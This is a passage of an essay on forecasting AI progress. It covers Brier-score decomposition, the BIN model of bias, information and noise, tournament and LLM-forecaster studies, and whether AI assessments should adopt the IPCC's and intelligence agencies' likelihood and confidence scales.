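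Whole governments can lack these skills. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many advanced economies, don't have the technical expertise to assess the most capable "frontier" models, though its executive summary gives no figure for "most". According to the summary, expertise in evaluating models is concentrated where companies build them, so the people best able to interpret a test result often work for the developer or nearby.

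Publishing more data won't solve this problem. An official in any country can download METR's results, but it takes experience with such tests to suspect that a jump in the score came from new testing software. A government without that experience has to trust someone else's interpretation, and it may not be able to tell whether that person is careful or just sounds confident.

### The Brier score

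The usual way to score probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe.

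Two forecasters give probabilities for ten events, five of which happen. The first says 50% every time, is always off by 0.5, and scores 0.25. The second says 90% for five of the events, four of which happen, and 10% for the other five, one of which happens.

| Forecast | Questions | Happened | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 1 × 0.81 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.85 |
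| Total | 10 | 5 | 1.70, or 0.17 per question |

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² ÷ N

resolution = Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² ÷ N

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Here the questions are grouped by forecast. Group k contains the nₖ questions with forecast fₖ, and a share oₖ of them resolved yes. N is the total number of questions, and ō is the share of all questions that resolved yes.

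Reliability measures calibration, and despite its name, a lower value is better. The second forecaster said 90% where 80% happened and 10% where 20% happened. Both groups are off by 0.1, so reliability is 0.01. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated events that happened from those that didn't. The groups came true 80% and 20% of the time against 50% overall, so both differ by 0.3 and resolution is 0.09. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and here it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Together:

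0.17 = 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25

If the second forecaster had said 80% and 20% instead, reliability would have been perfect and the score would have been 0.16. The forecaster's whole advantage over the person who always said 50% came from resolution, which lowered the score by 0.09, while imperfect calibration raised it by 0.01.

Ten questions are too few to rule out luck. Someone who assigned the five 90% forecasts and the five 10% forecasts at random would do at least this well about 10% of the time. In a competition with 50 such people, about five would look skilled. With 100 questions and the same proportions, luck would almost never produce this result.

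Scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable either. If only 5% of the events in a set happen, someone who forecasts 5% every time scores 0.0475. This is much better than 0.17, but the person has shown no ability to tell which events are more likely.

### Why resolution mixes information with skill

Suppose the second forecaster works at an AI company, and the questions are about that company's next model. The forecaster's resolution of 0.09 may come entirely from reading internal test results. An outsider could reach the same 0.09 by carefully analyzing public data. Murphy's formula gives them identical scores, although the insider might do no better than 50% on questions about a rival company.

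Conversely, an excellent judge with almost no evidence should give probabilities close to the overall frequency of such events. These forecasts will have good reliability but near-zero resolution, so the judge's record will look like that of someone who made no effort.

### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) proposed a different way of splitting forecast errors, called the BIN model. It illustrates the model with a game in which forecasters give the probability that two flips of a fair coin both land heads. The Brier scores below follow from that example.

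| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Sees neither toss | Always 25% | 0.188 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.125 |
| Sees the first toss but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 0% after tails, 60% after heads | 0.130 |
| Sees the first toss and mistakes an unrelated toss for the second | 100% if both show heads, otherwise 0% | 0.250 |

The last three forecasters all have the same useful information, the result of the first toss. The third adds a bias, a consistent error in one direction, which worsens the score only slightly here. The fourth adds noise, variation unrelated to the outcome, and scores worse than someone who saw nothing.

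For real events, Satopää and colleagues imagine a hidden quantity Z\*, the sum of everything that bears on the event, which happens if Z\* is above zero. A forecaster works from a personal reading of the signs, Z. The three components are then:

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*

information = covariance of Z and Z\*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

Covariance measures how closely two quantities move together. Z\* has a variance of 1, so information runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything. The forecaster turns the reading into a probability:

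forecast = Φ(Z ÷ √(1 − information))

Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. The formula assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, because they would otherwise correct for them.

Estimating these components requires forecasts of many events. A consistent overshoot is bias, variation in the forecasts that tracks the outcomes is information, and the remaining variation is noise.

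Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They used forecasts made 30 days before each answer was known. The table shows how much of the comparison group's expected Brier score each improvement removed.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals with training in probability, against those without | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
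| Trained people in teams, against trained people working alone | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters, against untrained individuals | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

The superforecasters' advantage comes to 46.6% of the untrained group's expected score. Half of that advantage comes from lower noise, about a third from lower bias, and about a sixth from better information. The training was meant to reduce biases, but it worked almost entirely by making people more consistent.

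These shares depend on how the model assigns credit, because the components interact. For example, removing noise helps a well-informed forecaster more than an uninformed one. Satopää and colleagues therefore calculated each contribution for every order in which the three could improve, and averaged the results. They also count overconfidence as noise, though many psychologists would call it a bias, and they acknowledge that the noise term could absorb systematic effects missing from the model. The lower noise is better established than the lower bias, which had a 90% probability under the model. Superforecasters also worked in teams and had been selected for their earlier scores, so the last row doesn't show the effect of giving an organisation's ordinary staff the same title.

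The main limitation of the BIN model for AI forecasting is that "information" means the information people used. Everyone in the tournament could read the same newspapers, but superforecasters scored 0.60 for information and untrained individuals scored 0.32, probably in large part because superforecasters searched harder and recognised what mattered. Finding and recognising relevant evidence are skills too, so the model separates types of error but doesn't separate access from ability. To do that, researchers have to control what the forecasters see.

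The results still suggest that an institute that can't get better data about AI can cheaply improve its forecasts by averaging two analysts' readings of the evidence. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), simple averaging of forecasts worked almost entirely by reducing noise. If two analysts' random errors are independent and equally large, averaging their readings halves the variance of the error.

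### When everyone hears the same arguments

Having people share what they know can narrow differences in information. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts exchange arguments in teams for several months in 2022 and encouraged them to persuade one another. At the end, the median expert on AI still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

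The two groups' odds differed by about a factor of eight. This gap survived months of discussion, so arguments that one side hadn't heard can't easily explain it. It more likely came from different starting assumptions, or from different views of how much a theoretical argument should count when there are no past cases. But the tournament equalised only the arguments each group heard. An expert who has trained neural networks for ten years has background knowledge that doesn't fit into a forum post, and people who choose to study extinction risks may have been worried from the start.

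In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts on questions whose answers were known by mid-year. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

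That result alone favours the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of nearly four (8.6 ÷ 2.3). Multiplying in a similar factor for every other AI question in the tournament would be a mistake, because faster general progress than expected could explain them all. The result is also weak evidence about extinction. Someone who correctly predicts that AI will soon win medals in mathematics can still be wrong that it will kill everyone, and the follow-up found no clear relationship between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk.

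### When everyone assumes the same AI

Forecasters can also disagree about the effects of AI because they expect different levels of AI progress. Researchers can remove this source of disagreement by asking everyone to assume the same level of progress and forecast its effects. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists to forecast the economy under fixed scenarios for AI progress, most of their disagreement was about what AI of a given capability would do to the economy, rather than how capable AI would become.

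An invented example shows how to tell the two apart. Gita and Hugo forecast annual economic growth in the 2030s.

| | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 30% | 3% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Hugo | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |

If Gita adopted Hugo's 40% and kept her own growth figures, her forecast would rise only to 2.4%. If she kept her 30% and adopted his growth figures, it would rise to 3.8%. New benchmark results would therefore narrow the gap between their forecasts only a little, while evidence on how quickly firms reorganise around new technology would narrow it much more.

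The same exercise is useful before commissioning research. If a ministry finds that its advisers disagree mainly about what would happen within each scenario, it shouldn't spend its budget on another survey about when general AI will arrive.

### Experiments with AI forecasters

Researchers can test how evidence affects forecasts much more cleanly with AI forecasters than with people. They can run a language model twice on the same question with different evidence, whereas they can't make a person forget what they have read.

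*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested models on biological hypotheses, such as whether a certain drug makes a gene less active in one type of cancer cell. For part of the test set, a model gave a probability before it saw any evidence and again after each of up to 16 related experimental results. The first probability shows what the model assumed beforehand, and the later changes show how it used the evidence.

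To compare models with different starting points, Igoe and colleagues measured each change on the scale of log odds:

weight of evidence = ln(odds after ÷ odds before)

Suppose one analyst moves from 10% to 25% after reading a report, and another moves from 50% to 75%. The first analyst's odds go from 1:9 to 1:3, and the second's go from 1:1 to 3:1. Both tripled their odds, so they treated the report as equally strong evidence. Their final forecasts differ only because their initial forecasts did.

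Half of the hypotheses were true, so always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would rank the true one higher about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. Yet neither model's Brier score was significantly better than 0.25, mostly because their probabilities were too low. Rescaling the probabilities corrected much of the miscalibration without changing the ranking, but required a set of hypotheses with known answers. The models also tended to change their probabilities more than the results justified, and the order of the evidence affected their answers.

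An expert with the same profile would know the subject well but state bad probabilities. It would be sensible to keep the expert's ranking and correct the probabilities, which takes much less effort than finding another expert.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, kept the evidence fixed and changed the training. They trained five versions of one model on thousands of questions about news events. All five saw the same questions with the same background information, which stopped at a set date, and differed only in the scoring rule that rewarded them. On 965 new questions, of which 28.5% came true, the results for two versions and the original model were:

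| Model | Brier score | Average calibration error | Chance of ranking a true event above a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.186 | 11.0 points | 72% |
| Trained on the Brier score | 0.165 | 5.7 points | 75% |
| Trained on a logarithmic score | 0.165 | 4.3 points | 74% |

The trained models scored better although they had no more evidence about the new questions. They gave low probabilities far more often than the original model did, so part of what they learned seems to be that most events in such questions don't happen. The two trained versions had almost the same Brier score, but one was slightly better at ranking and the other at calibration. In an analysis with the BIN model, versions with similar scores also differed in their mix of bias, information and noise. These differences are small, and Turtel and colleagues ran most versions only once, so another run could change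 the order of the versions.

Calibration can even come from a separate model. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to correct the forecasts of larger ones. The small model receives only the question and the first forecast, not the evidence behind it, and it generally made the forecasts more accurate. But it also improved the ranking of events, which plain rescaling can't do, so it isn't purely a calibrator. It was trained partly on human forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, and probably picked up some of the crowd's knowledge about which kinds of events happen.

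### With and without search

Many AI forecasters search the web before they answer, which again makes it hard to separate evidence from skill. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders of forecasting bots who had won prizes in recent AI tournaments. The builder of one of the best bots attributed its success to its research. To answer a question about the number of cities on a company's map, the bot had loaded the website, taken a screenshot and counted 29 dots, a number it could not have found just by reasoning well about probabilities.

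Two builders who finished in the top ten had no forecasting experience, but the organisers gave everyone a template that contained standard forecasting advice and averaged the answers of several models. The template and the models supplied the forecasting skill, so the builders could add value by improving the research. Their results therefore don't show that forecasting skill is unnecessary.

The simplest test is to run the same model on the same questions with and without search. The difference in score measures how much search helps that model. A fuller test is to swap the evidence between two models, as in this table of invented Brier scores.

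| | Evidence found by model A | Evidence found by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A forecasts | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Model B forecasts | 0.15 | 0.19 |

A finds better evidence than B, which improves scores by 0.04, but B makes better use of the same evidence, by 0.01. When each uses its own evidence, A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.19, so A looks like the better forecaster even though its lead comes from its search. The best combination is A's search with B's judgement. In real results the two effects would seldom separate this neatly, because some evidence helps only a forecaster who knows how to use it.

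Both tests fail if the answer leaks. A search on an old question may turn up an article from after the event, and switching search off doesn't help if that article was in the model's training data. Dai and colleagues avoided the second problem by using only questions whose answers became known after the training data of every model they tested ended. Dhawka and colleagues found that builders also worried about leaks and often tested their bots piecemeal. A bot's claimed accuracy on past questions therefore deserves little trust unless somebody has checked for leaks.

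### Does the skill carry over to general AI?

The only forecasts of general AI that can be scored so far are old predictions whose dates have passed. Sarma and colleagues cite Armstrong and Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that expert predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Most of these predictions were informal and had vague targets, so they are a poor test of modern methods, but they give no reason to think that expertise was enough to make a forecast accurate.

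The evidence for forecasting skill comes from questions with much shorter time horizons. The BIN analysis used only questions that stayed open for 180 days or less. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone can be well calibrated on whether a model will pass a certain score next year but badly calibrated on when AI will match human intelligence.

Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. Its probabilities stayed at about the right level overall, but it became much worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones. This hints that some forecasting skills transfer to new subjects better than others, and people may well be similar. Someone who has learned how rarely 95% confidence is justified can apply that lesson to a new subject, but they won't know which developments in it are important.

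Good forecasting habits can mislead in a new field. In the geopolitical tournament, the status quo changed in only about 19% of cases and most groups expected too much change, so forecasters succeeded partly by learning to expect less. Large changes have been common in AI benchmarks, and a forecaster who kept this habit would have been too cautious. This might explain why superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, although they may also have known less about AI.

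A single outcome may not show which of two forecasters is more skilled. Suppose one gives a 10% chance of general AI by 2030 and the other gives 40%. If it arrives by then, the evidence favours the second by a factor of four. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the first by a factor of only 1.5 (90 ÷ 60), which should hardly change anyone's opinion of either.

Intermediate predictions, such as those in *AI 2027* that its authors later graded, provide feedback sooner, but using them to forecast general AI still requires judgement. Sarma and colleagues trace disagreement about general AI to three questions: whether larger versions of present systems will be enough, how fast AI will spread through the economy, and how much AI will speed up its own development. Two people with identical records of predicting next year's benchmark results could still give opposite answers to the first question.

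A good record on short-term questions is therefore a strong reason to trust a forecaster about the next year or two of AI, provided some of the questions were about AI. It is a weak reason to trust their forecasts for 2040, because it mostly shows that they state probabilities carefully and consistently, though most people who predict general AI can't show even that.

### One file for evidence, another for judgement

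Forecasters can maintain this separation by keeping two files. The evidence file contains what anyone could check, with its source, date, original wording and grade. The judgement file contains everything the team decided, with a reason and a name for each decision. The possible entries below, which include an invented pilot, are for the earlier question of whether AI agents will handle most of a ministry's software maintenance by the end of 2029.

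| Entry | File |
|---|---|
| The top score on Epoch's Capabilities Index rose 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026 | Evidence |
| In a six-month pilot, agents closed 12% of the ministry's tickets without a person writing code | Evidence |
| The pilot's tickets were easier than usual | Judgement, until somebody measures it |
| AI progress has a 50% chance of staying steady | Judgement |
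| If it does, the event has a 25% chance of happening | Judgement |

A second team then gets the question and the evidence file, but doesn't see the first team's judgements until it has finished its own. The first team gave the slow, steady and fast branches weights of 25%, 50% and 25%, and put the chance of the event in those branches at 2%, 25% and 75%, so its forecast was 32%. Suppose the second team chooses the same weights but puts the chances at 2%, 5% and 60%, which makes its forecast 18%.

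Both teams had the same evidence and agree about the pace of AI, so their forecasts differ by 14 points only because they disagree about how the ministry would respond. They can discuss that, or ask someone who has managed a similar change. If neither can persuade the other, they can report both forecasts along with the average of 25%.

The first team can also repeat its judgements a few months later, using the same evidence file and without looking at its old answers. If it gets 32% the first time and 20% the second, the difference is noise or an unrecorded change of mind, and in either case the team shouldn't claim that its forecast is accurate to within a few points.

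This division of labour could help countries that have few AI specialists. The UN panel describes its report as a shared evidence base, and a government can use such a base without repeating the technical work behind it. The government's own officials are often the best judges of how their ministries would respond. They would still need outside help with entries about frontier models, preferably from more than one source and not only from the companies that built the models.

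The evidence files still depend on judgement, because someone had to choose what to include. If the first team searched only for signs of fast progress, it would give the second team a biased file, even if every entry were accurate. The file should also list the searches the first team ran and the items it left out, with reasons. The second team should spend some of its time looking for missing evidence, and when it finds some, both teams should redo their judgements.

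## Putting uncertainty into words and numbers

The two teams that studied the ministry's software maintenance ended with an average forecast of 25%. A minister will probably want this as a sentence, such as "AI agents are unlikely to handle most of the ministry's software maintenance by the end of 2029." On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" covers every probability from 0% to 33%, so the sentence would be just as correct if the teams had settled on 1%. The minister also can't tell from this sentence whether the forecast is based on years of records or on one pilot and some guesses.

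### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC has a separate scale for each of these. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defined likelihood as the probability of an outcome and gave each likelihood term a range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (optional) | 95–100% |
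| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (optional) | Over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (optional) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 97% probability is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely". Authors should use the most informative term that applies. The boundaries are also meant to be fuzzy, since few estimates are precise enough to distinguish 65% from 67%.

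Confidence is a judgement about how well a finding is supported, and has five levels from very low to very high. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. More of either usually means more confidence, but there is no formula. These claims about AI could illustrate the four extreme combinations:

| | Limited evidence | Robust evidence |
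|---|---|---|
| High agreement | AI agents do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones | Top scores on leading benchmarks have risen sharply since 2023 |
| Low agreement | AI will soon make its own development several times faster | Rising benchmark scores mean that general AI is close |

A forecaster's confidence in a probability is separate from the probability itself. A forecaster can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and might also give a 50% chance, with low confidence, that a secretive company will release a new model by June. One leaked email could move the second forecast to 90%, but only evidence that the coin is biased would move the first. Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, because it would make the second forecast look as well founded as the first.

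### When to use which

How much authors may report depends on how much they know. The guidance note has six cases, shown here with possible examples from AI.

| What is known | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous or its causes are poorly understood | Evidence and agreement only | Effect of AI companions on social cohesion |
| The direction but not the size | Confidence, if possible | How far AI lowers the expertise needed to make a biological weapon |
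| The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible | Computation in the largest training run of 2030 |
| A range | The probability of that range, if possible, otherwise confidence | When AI will complete month-long tasks |
| The probability of an event | A likelihood, with high or very high confidence | Whether the top score on a named benchmark will rise next year |
| A full probability distribution | Percentiles or a graph, with high or very high confidence | Next year's top score on that benchmark |

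In the last two cases, authors needn't state their confidence, and readers should take it to be high. The word "likely" on its own in an IPCC report therefore implies high confidence as well as a probability. Anyone who adopts the IPCC's term in a forecast about AI implies the same confidence, unless they say the evidence is weak.

The guidance also asks authors to present findings with low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and to explain why they included them. If one finding depends on another, they should grade the two separately. For example, a forecaster may be unsure whether AI agents will complete month-long tasks by 2029 but fairly sure that, if they do, software companies will hire fewer junior programmers. A single grade for the whole statement would hide the forecaster's greater confidence in the second claim.

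Every key finding needs a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence, the agreement and the reasoning behind the grade. A smaller team can use the evidence and judgement files for this purpose.

### Why people confuse them

Before 2010, IPCC authors used the terms inconsistently. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), the group assessing physical climate science mostly used likelihood, while the group assessing impacts mixed likelihood with confidence. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter on the history of these scales, explains that the group assessing ways to cut emissions rated evidence and agreement instead. The 2010 guidance gave all three groups the same rules, which the IPCC kept for its next round of reports.

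Despite the rules, both readers and the scientists who write the reports have trouble interpreting the terms (Dethier, 2023, *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*). For example, the IPCC reported in 2013 that climate sensitivity was "likely" between 1.5°C and 4.5°C (high confidence) and "very unlikely" above 6°C (medium confidence).

The first finding implies with high confidence that a value above 6°C is "unlikely", because values outside its range have at most a 33% chance in total. The second finding puts the chance of a value above 6°C at no more than 10%, but with only medium confidence. If confidence describes how well scientists understand values above 6°C, it can't be both high and medium.

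Philosophers have suggested attaching confidence to the probability range instead of the outcome. The evidence then strongly supports "no more than 33%" and moderately supports "no more than 10%". A forecaster can widen the range to gain confidence, or narrow it and accept less. This works well for AI too, since two analysts who disagree about whether an event has a 10% or a 25% chance may both have high confidence that the chance is below 33%.

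Dethier found another source of confusion in the statistics behind the word "likely". The IPCC drew on three studies for the warming that humans had caused by 2010–2019.

| Estimate | Human-caused warming |
|---|---|
| Ribes and colleagues | 0.89–1.17°C |
| Gillett and colleagues | 0.92–1.30°C |
| Haustein and colleagues | 0.94–1.22°C |
| IPCC's "likely" range | 0.8–1.3°C |

The first study's interval is Bayesian, so given the study's assumptions there is a 90% probability that the true value lies inside it. The second comes from classical statistics, where 90% is how often such intervals would contain the true value if researchers repeated the procedure many times. The IPCC took the smallest range, to a tenth of a degree, that covered all three. Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood is best read as a score for how well a claim fits the evidence under the best available method, and that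 using it directly in a decision calculation takes extreme care.

AI forecasts mix different kinds of uncertainty estimates. METR's intervals come from resampling tasks, while an expert's 80% range is a personal judgement. A forecaster who combines them should say that the result is also a judgement. The forecaster should state it as a probability they would act on themselves, because officials will use it to decide what to do.

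The IPCC also weakens its claims when it knows that studies leave out some uncertainty. Two studies of warming from greenhouse gases had 90% intervals, which would justify "very likely", but the IPCC called the combined range only "likely" because the studies relied on imperfect assumptions. Dethier sensibly suggests lowering the likelihood if the missing uncertainty would clearly weaken support for the claim, and lowering the confidence if nobody knows which way it would shift the result.

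Kwa and colleagues' 80% interval for month-long tasks would have been a good candidate for such a downgrade because it did not account for changes in the trend.

### "Likely" in intelligence reports

Intelligence agencies have their own scales. The US standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), and British analysts use the probability yardstick.

| US term | Range | UK term | Range |
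|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

These ranges don't overlap, so a "likely" outcome can't also be "very likely". The IPCC's "likely" extends to 100% and therefore includes "very likely". US and UK intelligence analysts would call a 60% chance "likely", but an IPCC author would call it "about as likely as not". A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale, a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. Officials who work on both climate and security may encounter all three scales.

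The UK yardstick has gaps between its probability ranges, so analysts don't have to argue about whether something is just above or just below a boundary. But it has no word for some probabilities, such as 22% or 52%.

The US directive ICD 203 forbids intelligence analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The IPCC regularly combines the two, as in "likely with high confidence". The ICD 203 rule seems better for most readers, who could easily take "likely, with low confidence" to mean "not very likely".

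### What readers make of the words

A scale with exact definitions helps only if readers apply the definitions. David Budescu and colleagues tested this in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), with 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probability they thought each one expressed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely".

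Misreading a phrase like "very likely" can have a large effect on a decision. Suppose a forecaster uses it to mean 95% and the reader takes it to mean 70%. The reader then sees a 30% chance that the event won't happen, six times the 5% the forecaster meant, and may spend far too much preparing for that case.

Some of Budescu's participants saw the range printed beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Their answers matched the IPCC's definitions more closely, and they distinguished more clearly between the terms. The benefit appeared across countries and languages. Some misreading remained, but adding the range takes very little effort. A table of definitions at the front of the report is a poor substitute, because people who read about a finding in a news article won't see it.

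Mastrandrea and colleagues pointed to evidence that people interpret the same likelihood term differently depending on how severe the consequences seem. This matters for AI because one report may use "unlikely" for both a delay in chip deliveries and the loss of control over an AI system.

Another problem with describing low probabilities is that words such as "unlikely" draw attention to the chance that something won't happen. Experiments published in 2025 compared them with positive phrases such as "a small probability". Participants who read the negative wording tended to think that scientists agreed less and had weaker evidence, although both phrases described a low chance. In one of the experiments, 76% of participants had never heard of the IPCC, so they almost certainly didn't know its definitions.

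This could lead people to dismiss a low-probability risk because they mistakenly think the scientists were guessing, even if they correctly conclude that the event probably won't happen. Forecasters can avoid this problem by stating both probabilities, as in "There is a 10% chance that the model helps an attacker, and a 90% chance that it doesn't." Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend such paired statements because people also react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving.

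### How two international reports express certainty

The two main international assessments of AI take a looser approach. In the executive summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that it is "plausible" that progress could slow, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically by 2030. They give no probability for any of these outcomes and no table that defines "plausible". The sentence rules out almost nothing, which may be fair given the evidence, but a reader could assume the three outcomes are equally likely.

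The wording is also loose where data exist. The report's list of recent developments includes AI agents "reliably" completing some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, but gives no success rate. A manager could take "reliably" to mean 99% when the best agents had scored 80% or less in tests. The summary is more careful about the kind of evidence behind each risk. It separates documented harms from those that remain uncertain, and notes that data on the prevalence of AI-generated scams and blackmail are limited.

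The assessment used forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute as well as the OECD's scenarios. Borrowing forecasts lets an assessment include numbers without requiring its contributors to agree on them, but it leaves readers unsure whether the contributors believe those numbers.

More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from over 30 countries. But its disclaimer states that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback. A newspaper that writes "100 experts warn" therefore claims more agreement than the report does.

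The July 2026 report from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no fixed scale for uncertainty either. It mostly uses "may", "could" and "potentially", and some of its boldest forecasts have no hedge. Its main takeaway on AI science is that the field is advancing towards agentic networks "and, ultimately, self-improving systems". A list of long-term developments includes "exponential acceleration of the technology". Neither forecast comes with a date, a probability or a condition. On the IPCC's grid, both would probably rate as limited evidence with low agreement.

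The Panel's 40 members describe the report as a "broad consensus" and add that none of them is expected to endorse every point. This is reasonable for a document with 40 authors, but readers can't tell from it where the members disagree. Suppose the report had 100 findings and each member rejected five. "Broad consensus" would describe the report whether the rejections were spread evenly, so that each finding had the support of 38 members, or all 40 members rejected the same five findings.

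The Panel handles disagreement much better in its chapter on the economy. At the low end of the estimates it sets out, AI adds less than 1% to total factor productivity (a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital) over ten years. At the high end is a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. The Panel explains that the estimates differ because researchers make different assumptions about adoption and about how easily AI can replace people, so readers can see what would bring the experts closer to agreement.

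A section on evidence gaps lists seven areas in which the Panel can't yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect on jobs and the risk of engineered pandemics. This list partly serves as a confidence scale, but it covers only whole topics, so readers can't use it to tell a well-supported sentence about jobs from a guess.

### Should AI reports adopt the IPCC's scales?

Fixed terms would let readers compare editions of a report. According to the web page for the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027. If "potentially accelerating" becomes "probably accelerating" in that report, readers won't know whether the evidence changed or a different person wrote the sentence. With fixed terms, the panel would need to explain a change from "low confidence" to "medium confidence".

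Fixed terms also make it possible to check the writers' calibration. If a report calls 30 separate events "likely" on the IPCC's scale, about 20 or more should happen. If only 12 do, chance is an unlikely explanation. Climate scientists may wait decades for such a test, but many AI forecasts can be checked within two years, so an AI panel could learn from its mistakes by the third edition of its report.

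The first argument against requiring likelihoods is that many of the most important questions about AI fall into the first rows of the guidance table, where the evidence is too weak for the IPCC's rules to allow a likelihood. A panel that felt obliged to give one anyway would produce numbers based on little evidence, and readers would remember those numbers.

A fixed scale can also exclude knowledge that doesn't fit it. *Uncertainty* argues that once every key finding needs a calibrated term, findings from fields such as anthropology no longer count as key. It also describes how the IPCC left rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets out of its 2007 assessment, though it noted the exclusion. Someone building a sea wall needed to know about that kind of poorly understood risk. In AI, a fixed scale might similarly exclude interviews with nurses about how a diagnostic tool changes their work,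 or an unfamiliar way for many agents to fail together.

Words also work badly for very small probabilities. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced two estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, 3% and 0.38%. On the IPCC's scale, these become "extremely unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely", and few readers would guess from those words that the first is about eight times the second.

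Finally, governments can use the scale for political ends. They approve each IPCC summary sentence by sentence, and *Uncertainty* recounts how Saudi Arabia's delegates repeatedly used the rules on calibrated language to challenge the text at the 2021 session. They objected to "unequivocally" and argued against replacing "main" with "dominant" because "dominant" wasn't a calibrated term. German delegates, by contrast, asked why some findings weren't stated as facts, which the guidance permits when the evidence is overwhelming.

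This last objection has less force for AI for now. The safety report's writers and the UN panel's members had full discretion over what they wrote, so no government could delay a sentence by disputing its wording. The danger will grow if governments later gain the right to approve the text.

On balance, AI reports should adopt part of the system. Ratings of evidence and agreement would suit every key finding, including those from interviews and case studies, because these ratings don't require a number. Reports should give probabilities only for events that readers can later check, and should state them as numbers, with or without a word such as "likely". For contested findings, a panel could also publish a count, such as "31 of 40 members agreed". Readers would learn more from this than from a general disclaimer, though members who fear pressure from an employer or government might need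 to vote anonymously.

### How much evidence should policy wait for?

However well a finding is worded, governments still have to decide whether to act on it. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may come first. The UN panel uses the same term and adds that evidence lags behind AI development.

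In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued that AI policy should rest on credible evidence and careful analysis, and that governments should help produce that evidence. They proposed, for example, that companies disclose more about their safety practices and that the law protect outside researchers who test models in good faith.

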